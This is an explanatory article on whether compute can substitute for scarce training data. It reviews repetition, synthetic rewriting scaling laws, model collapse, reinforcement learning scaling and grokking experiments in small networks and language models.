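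Better regularisation and ensembling could postpone a shortage of text somewhat. The models that Kim and colleagues trained performed as well as a standard method, which already repeated its data, would with two to four times as much text. If the same held for trillions of tokens, and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would gain between ten and eighteen months. Gains at the upper end would also require far more compute. Compute now grows fivefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years, and a developer that needed that much more to make up for missing data would soon be short of compute instead.

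The largest test of four epochs used 44 billion unique tokens, and most of the newer experiments used at most a few billion, far less than leading companies use. The figures also apply to repeating a whole collection evenly, while companies often repeat their best sources more than the rest. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the repeats on fewer passages raises the loss even when the total number of repeated tokens is the same. Repeating one part of the text several times before moving to the next was also worse than spreading the repeats out.

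The rate doesn't apply to every stage of training either. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, which may each be thousands of words long. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same compute, training for more epochs on fewer solutions can work better than training on a larger set of new ones.

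## Using compute to make new training data

Developers who run short of text can use compute to make more training data. A language model can rewrite existing documents, so that the next model trains on the same content in new words. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own successful attempts at tasks. RL needs little new text, but it needs many tasks and a way to grade the attempts.

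### A scaling law for rewritten text

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, asked how much of a training set should consist of rewrites if the developer also has to pay for writing them. A rewriting model turned web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. The resulting law changes the 2022 formula in two places:

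L = E(w) + A/N^α + B/T^β + P·(1 − w)^s·R

Here w is the share of the processed tokens T that are rewrites. The last term is a penalty for repeating human-written text, adapted from the law of Lovelace and colleagues. R is the number of passes over that text after the first, and P and s are fitted constants.

The irreducible loss E depends on w because even a model that had learned its training mixture perfectly would predict other kinds of text less well:

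E(w) = E₀ − λₙ·ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)w) − λₛ·ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)w)

λₙ is the weight of the test text that human-written data covers better, and ρₙ is how densely the rewrites cover it by comparison. λₛ and ρₛ are the equivalent quantities for test text that the rewrites cover better. As w rises, the λₙ term raises the loss because human text is disappearing from the mixture, and the λₛ term lowers it because rewrites are coming in. The table applies the fitted constants for a test of 16 kinds of text, with the loss in bits per byte.

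| Share of rewrites | Irreducible loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 33% | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.790 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenth.

Producing a rewritten token takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriting model, half for reading the source and half for writing. A rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters uses twice as much compute per token as training a 0.55-billion-parameter model on it, but only 5 per cent as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model. The best share of rewrites therefore rises with the budget, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 per cent at 10^22.

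The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used it to forecast runs 33 times as large, with errors of at most 1.4 per cent. Of four 22-billion-parameter models, the one trained on 32 per cent rewrites had the lowest loss, 0.983, compared with 1.061 for human text alone. It also had a lower loss than the model that produced the rewrites on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the training compute, although that model was slightly better on average (0.972).

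This experiment doesn't show that compute can replace missing text. Human text was plentiful, and the rewriter had trained on collections of mathematics and code that the web pages largely lacked. Using 100 per cent rewrites gave the best results on mathematics and code tests, probably because the rewrites passed on some of the rewriter's knowledge of those subjects.

### When rewriting beats repetition

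Roberts and colleagues tested a real data shortage by allowing only 5 billion tokens of human-written text. The model that rewrote this text was the same size as the model they wanted to train and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens. It learned to follow instructions by training on 4,000 examples written by a stronger model, about 7 million tokens in all. Little outside knowledge could therefore enter through the rewrites.

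The next table shows a 3-billion-parameter model with enough compute to train on the human text 24 times. The developer could spend that compute on repeating the text or on generating rewrites of it and training on those.

| Training data | Loss (bits per byte) |
| --- | --- |
| Human text only, end of run | 1.512 |
| Human text only, best point in the run | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only, best point in the run | 1.264 |
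| 47% rewrites | 1.178 |
| 71% rewrites | about 1.165 |

In the best mixture, the model trained on just under five passes of the human text and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, equivalent to nearly twelve different versions of the whole collection. With compute for only three passes, the best share was 13 per cent. At every model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, some mixture beat the best run on human text alone.

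Rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget. On question answering, repetition was better than rewriting up to a budget of six passes for the largest model and nine for the 1-billion-parameter model, and at all budgets but one for the smallest. This may be because a rewrite rewords facts without adding any.

The comparison may be somewhat biased against repetition, because Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model that processed 2.5 billion tokens, not on heavily repeated text. Kim and colleagues had found that much stronger weight decay makes repetition less harmful. Rewrites helped less with another collection of human text, so the best shares don't hold for every dataset.

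Earlier studies, which Roberts and colleagues summarise, did not count the compute used to produce the rewrites. One of them, which used over a thousand models, found that the best mixtures contained about 30 per cent rephrased text. Another projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter model is evidence against that projection only where human text is plentiful, because the largest model in the experiment with limited text had 3 billion parameters.

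### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that models trained on other models' output may get worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this problem, called model collapse, as models gradually losing information about the real data. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output becomes narrow and repetitive.

Sampling alone can cause the early losses. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that reproduces this rate writes 100,000 new documents. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents can't learn it. Rewriting carries less of this risk, because every rewrite starts from a real document.

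*Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This need not conflict with the best share of 32 per cent, because the proof concerns how well a model learns the distribution of the human data. If the test text has that distribution, the formula for E(w) also gives a best share of zero. In the fits to individual kinds of text, the best share stayed at zero for Wikipedia and two collections of ordinary web pages at every budget tested. Rewrites helped mainly with kinds of text that the human collection covered badly. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) likewise finds, in a much simpler model, that synthetic data can either degrade or improve learning.

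Collapse is severe when each model trains only on the output of the one before. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that adding natural data reduces it for many kinds of simple model. Natural data also helped in the language model experiments in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Synthetic text mixed with original web text gave better results than synthetic text alone for every rewriting instruction tested, largely because the web text restored everyday language understanding.

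*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents collapse but doesn't by itself make each model better than the last. Roberts and colleagues tested only one round of rewriting. To keep out text that earlier models had written, they also excluded web pages from 2023 onwards, which developers who need recent pages can't do.

### How reinforcement learning turns tasks into data

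Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a typical form of RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). An answer's advantage is its mark minus the average mark of the 16. If four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The model writes its own training text, and the developer uses compute to generate it.

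If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a task is useful only while the model solves it some of the time. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher final score when they dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time. For problems the model can't solve, it needs other training data before RL. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more worked solutions to these problems, trains the model on them, and starts RL only when the model begins to succeed.

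So the shortage moves from text to environments, each of which consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader. Khatri and colleagues had about 52,000 training problems and used more compute by training on them repeatedly. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), graders that check only the final result take little compute but give a weak signal, while models that score intermediate steps take more compute.

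RL also gets little information from each operation. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments, an answer could be about 14,000 tokens long and received only one score. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

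### How far RL scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on experiments and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

S = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

S is the share of answers the model gets right, S₀ is its starting score and S_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the score rises with compute. With b at about 2, as in their best recipe, the model makes 80 per cent of the possible gain by twice C_mid, 94 per cent by four times and 99 per cent by ten times.

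In pretraining, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible loss. In the RL example, a tenfold increase from C_mid removes 98 per cent of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Well above C_mid, the gap also shrinks as a power of compute, but with a far larger exponent than in pretraining.

The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the tasks. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61 per cent. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer had raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52 to 61 per cent. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the second half, though on problems from the same collection as the training tasks. The formula assumes a fixed set of tasks, so it can't predict the effect of doubling their number.

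Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare extra compute for RL with extra compute for inference. Using 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3 showed a similar slope.

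Like Epoch AI, Ord argues that these gains took little extra compute only because RL started so small. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's launch chart suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute. He estimated that a gain as large as that between GPT generations would take a million times as much RL compute.

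The estimate of a million is very rough, since it combines ratios from different models and tests. It also assumes that methods stay the same, although Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can raise the ceiling. Ord's argument about cost is stronger because it doesn't depend on the exact slope. Any method becomes expensive to scale once it uses most of the training budget. Ord expected some further gains from RL and more from inference, so the fact that scores on Epoch AI's index rose steadily until September 2026 doesn't refute him.

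*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the returns to RL depend on pretraining. The researchers used chess because every move is easy to check. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on puzzles. Their runs covered only the early part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to the score. That amount grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The loss after pretraining also predicted the score after RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

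In chess, a small compute budget was best spent almost entirely on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20-million-parameter model. Pretraining data therefore makes later RL compute more productive, and a developer can't simply swap one for the other.

Researchers still disagree about when the curve levels off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a steady gain per tenfold increase to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The run on mathematics alone followed the steady gain more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for a single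 RL agent follows a power law in compute.

### Whether RL creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it more likely to use methods it already has. They often test this by letting a model try each problem many times. If it has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

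In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models without RL matched or beat RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mainly sharpens existing abilities. However, Liu and colleagues found that longer RL training let a model solve a wider range of problems, and Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines existing skills into new ones.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, training improved the models' results with one attempt per problem but worsened them with 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, Qwen improved from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

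The researchers also compared the solution methods in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, using 16 answers to each question from before RL and 16 from after. RL reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the later answers used a method that didn't appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These methods may not have been new to the model, since 16 samples have a 44 per cent chance of missing a method that it uses 5 per cent of the time.

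Shen and colleagues could study RL's effects more closely in chess, where they could look up the probability of every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

The dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. A network gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so in a trivial sense it already contains every solution. But a method that works once in a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Without such a check, users mostly need the method to be made reliable. If RL mainly makes existing methods more reliable, though, it depends on pretraining to supply them, and more RL compute alone won't make up for methods the model didn't learn from the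 pretraining text.

RL's gains don't reliably carry over to other tasks. After Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but didn't help on every task. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which RL strengthens whichever strategies succeed on the training tasks. In their model, performance on another task improves if the task needs those strategies and declines if it needs ones that RL has suppressed.

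### Compute and data where answers can and can't be checked

The contrast between compute and data is much weaker where a computer can check the answers. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours productively on about 52,000 problems, because the model kept writing new answers to learn from. The developer still needs a well-pretrained model and a supply of tasks at the right difficulty. More compute eventually brings little gain unless the tasks, the model or the method improves.

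Data remains much closer to a fixed limit where answers are hard to check. Using a model to rewrite human text can delay the harm from repeating it, but can't supply a skill that both the text and the model lack. A developer could have another model grade the answers, but training would then also reward answers that the grader wrongly approves. Success in mathematics doesn't reliably carry over to skills such as research judgement, so these still need good human examples or tasks that someone can grade.

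## Grokking, or generalisation that comes late in training

On some small tasks, a network memorises its training examples while getting almost every new example wrong, then gets almost every new one right after far more training on the same examples. This late improvement is called grokking. More training on examples a network has already fitted usually does little for its performance on new ones. Some people see grokking as proof that compute can take the place of data, since no data is added during training. Others point out that it happens only when the network has enough data to begin with.

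### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 plus 50 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. Their best-known task was division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. With 97 values for x and 96 for y, the full table has 9,312 equations. They trained the network on a random half of these and tested it on the other half. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about the order of the numbers, such as 5 coming after 4.

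The network, a small transformer of the kind used in language models, had about 400,000 parameters. It answered nearly all the training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to full accuracy only after nearly a million steps. At 512 equations a step, it needed about 100 passes over the data to memorise and over 100,000 to generalise.

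The researchers left out weight decay in this run to make the delay extreme and emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, where each run had 100,000 steps, networks needed less than half as much data to generalise with weight decay as with most other changes to training. On some operations, networks never generalised within that budget. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95 per cent of the table.

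### How a network moves from memorising to generalising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their main network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It ended up with this method:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113.
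2. It combines the two positions with trigonometric identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to find the angle for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

At any one frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, which peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers kept only those five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70 per cent. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply.

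Because they knew the final method, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples with those frequencies removed.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network fitted its training pairs without using the five frequencies |
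| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It relied more and more on the five frequencies, but still failed on new pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change. By epoch 9,400 the network had already built a working method for addition, and training only had to remove the memorised answers that interfered with it. Measurements like these can't yet predict when a network will grok, because making them requires knowing the method it ends up with.

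Why would training replace one perfect solution with another? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an answer based on weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. To do so it needs higher scores for the right answers, which normally takes larger parameters, and these raise the second term. Training therefore favours whichever internal mechanism, or circuit, produces the most confidence for a given size of parameters.

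A memorising circuit stores something for each example, so it needs larger parameters as the training set grows. A generalising circuit, which carries out the arithmetic, works for every example and needs parameters no larger for 10,000 examples than for 5,000. Above some number of examples, the generalising circuit therefore needs smaller parameters than the memorising one. Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn, so that the network memorises first. Varma and colleagues checked both conditions with a simple simulation of two competing circuits. When both learned at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed, and when the generalising circuit needed the larger parameters, the network never generalised.

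To test the theory on real networks, researchers trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data to make them generalise. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, but the generalising networks didn't.

The theory also led Varma and colleagues to look for two effects that nobody had reported. Both depend on the critical data size, which is the number of training examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If a network that has already grokked then trains on fewer examples than that, it should go back to memorising, an effect they call ungrokking. When they tested this, the network's accuracy on new examples fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. Near the critical size, a network might instead end up with a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of their 200 runs near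 that size clearly did so, and one of them levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy.

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because the network in the 2022 experiment grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training also pushes parameters to be small, but more weakly, which would also explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses these two studies to explain grokking.

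### Was compute missing, or data?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* presents grokking as a matter of compute. It describes a "data wall" that holds a model back until much more training, with no new data, leads it to a general solution. Power and colleagues had more cautiously suggested that compute could be traded for data in their small tables, and thought it worth checking whether this was also true of other datasets.

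Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, emphasise the role of data. In their account, a network with too few examples only memorises, one with about the critical number memorises first and generalises later, and one with many more does both at nearly the same time. In their test on addition modulo 113, networks with 1,000 or 1,500 examples didn't reach even 50 per cent accuracy on new pairs. Networks with about 2,000 memorised within 500 steps and generalised after about 3,500. With still more examples, the delay almost disappeared.

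Ungrokking is the best evidence that data can be a strict limit. A network that has already learned a perfect method loses it when trained further on too few examples. A lack of compute can't explain this loss, because the extra training caused it.

The measured critical size of the training set depends on how long researchers train. For addition modulo 113, Zhu and colleagues found a critical size of about 2,000 examples, while Varma and colleagues put it below 1,500. Varma and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and some stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A researcher who had stopped earlier would have concluded that those networks needed more data. There is probably a minimum below which no amount of training helps, but many networks that seem short of data are above it and only need more compute.

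### The exchange rate between data and compute

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried to measure how much each input matters. The study set up 384 runs on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using simple networks without the attention layers of a transformer. The runs covered three network widths, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, and training sets of 30, 50, 70 and 97 per cent of the table. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 per cent accuracy on new examples within 150,000 steps. For those runs, the number of steps t followed roughly

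t ∝ W^(−0.27) · u^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where W is the width, u the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2^2.04, or about four.

The saving in compute is smaller. Each step in these runs processed the whole training set, so a step with twice the data takes about twice the compute. Kataria's formula for compute leaves this out, but if it is included, the compute needed is proportional to u^(−1.04), so doubling the data only halves it. The table compares each training set with one that covers 80 per cent of the pairs.

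| Share of the table | Training pairs (modulo 113) | Steps needed | Compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10,215 | 1× | 1× |
| 40% | 5,108 | 4.1× | 2.1× |
| 30% | 3,831 | 7.4× | 2.8× |
| 20% (extrapolated) | 2,554 | 17× | 4.2× |
| 10% (extrapolated) | 1,277 | 70× | 8.7× |

When the training data covers between 30 and 97 per cent of the table, a developer with half the data can make up for it with about twice the compute and still reach almost full accuracy. Both readings of grokking hold in this range, since either more compute or more data would bring generalisation sooner. Ordinary text is different, because later repeats of it lose their value.

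The last row of the table is almost certainly wrong. It implies that with about nine times the compute, a network could learn addition from 1,277 pairs, which is fewer than Zhu and colleagues' networks had when they failed to generalise. A power law has no minimum number of pairs, so it always predicts that more training will eventually be enough.

The exchange rate between data and training steps also gets much worse before data reaches the minimum. Power and colleagues measured this in networks learning to combine rearrangements of five objects. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point of data removed raised the number of steps needed by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore take five to eight times as many steps (1.4^5 to 1.5^5), whereas Kataria's law predicts less than 1.5 times as many. Kataria studied a different task and network, but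 also used at least 30 per cent of the table for training, too much to show such a steep rise. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) also fits an exponential curve to grokking time against data, in experiments with the prime 139, and Varma and colleagues describe the rise as faster than exponential.

Kataria's fit also excludes the 59 completed runs that didn't grok in time. These are the slowest cases, so the law probably understates how quickly the training required rises when data or weight decay is low. In a separate analysis that included them, every factor's effect had the same direction as in the fit.

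Kataria also claims a sharp boundary in weight decay. Nearly all the runs with weight decay of at least 1.0 grokked, compared with fewer than 60 per cent at 0.1. Kataria concludes that weaker weight decay suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. The runs can't show this, because they all stopped at 150,000 steps, and the network in the 2022 experiment needed nearly a million steps to generalise without weight decay. Many of the runs that failed to grok may have needed more training.

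Kataria's *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, another paper on the same runs, suggests that developers could use the law to set compute budgets without trial runs. The law is accurate enough for a rough plan. When Kataria left out all the runs with a particular setting and predicted them from the rest, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. These tests used the same two arithmetic tasks, though, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the law is on other problems.

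### When more data slows learning down

More data doesn't always speed up generalisation once there is enough of it. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to produce the table of scores that a standard method uses to align two five-letter DNA strings. The networks reached high accuracy in the fewest steps with a training set of intermediate size, and took longer with larger sets. On three-digit multiplication, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

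To look for the cause, So and colleagues studied simpler systems, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their neighbours. Under one rule, no single cell predicts the result. In a small sample, however, some cells will by chance appear to predict it. These accidental clues, which fade as the sample grows, seem to help the network start learning the rule. When the researchers deliberately added such clues to the training data, networks generalised sooner, even though the test examples contained none.

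This exception is limited because it depends on the task and concerns how many steps the network takes to reach a given accuracy, not whether it gets there. But it means Kataria's exponent of two can't be a general law of how data affects learning time.

### The delay depends on the method

Better training can remove much or all of the delay in grokking, so the compute it requires is not fixed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that grokking depends heavily on how large the values of a network's parameters are, including at the start of training. They could produce grokking on images, text and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminate it on arithmetic.

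Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, removed the delay in another way. They first trained a smaller network until it did moderately well on new examples, then copied its embeddings into a larger network before training that one. The larger network generalised without a long period of memorisation.

With the same half of the table as training data, a better starting point can make most of the million steps used in 2022 unnecessary. In such cases, a better algorithm would have helped more than a modest increase in compute or data, so neither was the main limit.

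### Whether larger networks need more data

Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks need more examples before they generalise well, but Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. In their experiments, a network of width 32 needed 4,000 examples to get nearly every new sum right, while one of width 64 needed 3,000.

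| | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Classifying film reviews | Addition modulo 113 |
| Widths compared | 16–256 | 32–64 |
| Starting parameters | Ten times the usual size | As in earlier arithmetic experiments |
| Standard of success | About 80% accuracy | Nearly 100% accuracy |
| Larger networks need | More data | Less data |

The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflicting results. Modular addition follows an exact rule, which a larger network may be able to represent more efficiently. Film reviews follow no such rule, so a larger network's extra capacity mostly lets it fit chance patterns in the training set.

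The enlarged starting parameters may matter too. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the time to generalise is about ln(w₀/w\*)/γ, where w₀ is the overall size of the parameters at the start, w\* is the size at which the network generalises, and γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. Multiplying the starting size by ten therefore adds about 2.3/γ to the time. If w₀ grows faster than w\* as networks get larger, larger networks take longer to generalise, and in a run of limited length this would look like a need for more data.

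Neither explanation has been tested directly. Zhu and colleagues compared model sizes on reviews, and Huang and colleagues compared them on arithmetic. A convincing test would vary model size on both tasks with the same starting parameters and weight decay.

Huang and colleagues also use model size to connect grokking with double descent. In double descent, performance on new examples first improves as models get larger, then gets worse, then improves again. In their explanation, larger networks can memorise more examples but need fewer examples before generalising becomes more efficient than memorising.

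With roughly 3,000 sums to train on, a network of width 8 is too small to memorise them all, so it has to learn part of the rule to lower its training loss. A network of width 32 can memorise everything, and with 2,600 examples it did only that. A network of width 64 trained on 3,000 examples memorised first and then grokked. Performance on new sums can therefore fall and rise again as the network grows. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already argued that both effects occur because patterns that generalise well can be slower to learn than those that don't. They showed that when networks of different sizes all train for the same time, accuracy on new examples can improve late as size increases, just as it does during one long run.

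Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked how large a network must be to memorise its training data before it generalises. On modular division, they found that small networks often generalise immediately, even when they are large enough to memorise the whole training set. Grokking appears at about the network size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

The networks can store an estimated 0.785 bits per parameter. The time they needed to memorise the training answers was about 12·e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. Half the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits, which would fill half the capacity of a network with 110,000 parameters. By this formula, that network needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise the data, and one five times as large needs fewer than 40. The time to generalise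 falls much more slowly with size, so larger networks memorise the data before they generalise.

Their formulas also predicted that with half the table as training data, no size of network would consistently grok for primes above about 168, because larger primes give larger tables and so more training examples. For the primes 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at each network size they tested showed no delay. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the delay shrinks when data is plentiful. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, since a larger network can need fewer examples and still spend longer in a memorised state.

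The writer Gwern Branwen, a prominent advocate of scaling, has hesitated to count grokking as a benefit of scale. The networks are tiny, and if the benefit came from size, it would be strange for them to need weight decay to restrain them further. Later evidence mostly supports this doubt. In Kataria's runs, doubling the width cut the number of steps by only a factor of 1.2 while roughly quadrupling the compute per step, so wider networks took over three times as much compute to grok. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found grokking in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. Longer training clearly matters, but it is a different use of compute from building a larger model.

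### Grokking in language models

Language models train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, whereas the networks above trained on their examples hundreds or thousands of times. The pretraining dataset is also enormous, and in the arithmetic experiments the delay disappeared when data was plentiful. Both facts suggest that grokking should be rare in pretraining, or at least hard to see.

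Li, Fan and Zhou report a form of grokking in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its training. They grouped training passages by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched these groups with benchmark questions on similar subjects. Benchmark scores rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. Different groups improved at different times, so the model as a whole showed no single jump.

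The evidence for grokking here is weak. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues tested the model only after extra fine-tuning, which may have affected the results, and had no held-out text to compare with the training passages. Li and colleagues also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group will show a jump at that point however gradually the model as a whole improves. A low loss on a passage also doesn't show that the model had memorised it, since the model could predict some passages accurately before it had seen them.

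Muckatira and colleagues designed a closer equivalent of the original experiment. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested their grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. For each pair, they checked whether the phrase that determined which sentence was correct had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six types of grammar that met their conditions, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy earlier on phrases they had seen than on phrases they hadn't.

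The models learned to handle familiar phrases before they applied the rule to unfamiliar ones. This resembles grokking but is much milder, because the models didn't memorise their training text and then stay at chance on everything else for a long time. Phrases in the training text may also contain more common words, which could make them easier even without memorisation. The researchers compared their results with random divisions of the sentences, but that doesn't remove this systematic difference.

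Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect gradual change in language models. Modular arithmetic has only two kinds of solution, one that memorises and one that is exactly right. Predicting text, by contrast, takes many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and a model learns them at different speeds. Individual skills might still appear suddenly without causing a visible jump in the average loss.

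When Zhu and colleagues forced a small language model to grok, the change was much less abrupt than in arithmetic. On film reviews, the model's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent until about step 350,000 and then rose to 87 per cent, but only because the researchers had enlarged its starting parameters and weakened its weight decay. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, training on 10 per cent of the data instead of all of it lowered accuracy by only about 5 per cent, and there was no sharp minimum amount of data below which the model learned nothing useful.

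Language models also have to memorise many facts that follow no rule, such as names and dates. Huang and colleagues imitated this by training networks on modular addition and random facts at the same time. A network then had to be about 1,570 times as large to generalise on the addition as when it trained on addition alone. If the same thing happens in language models, a larger model could acquire some skills suddenly because it has enough capacity to both memorise facts and learn rules, without a long period of repeated training.

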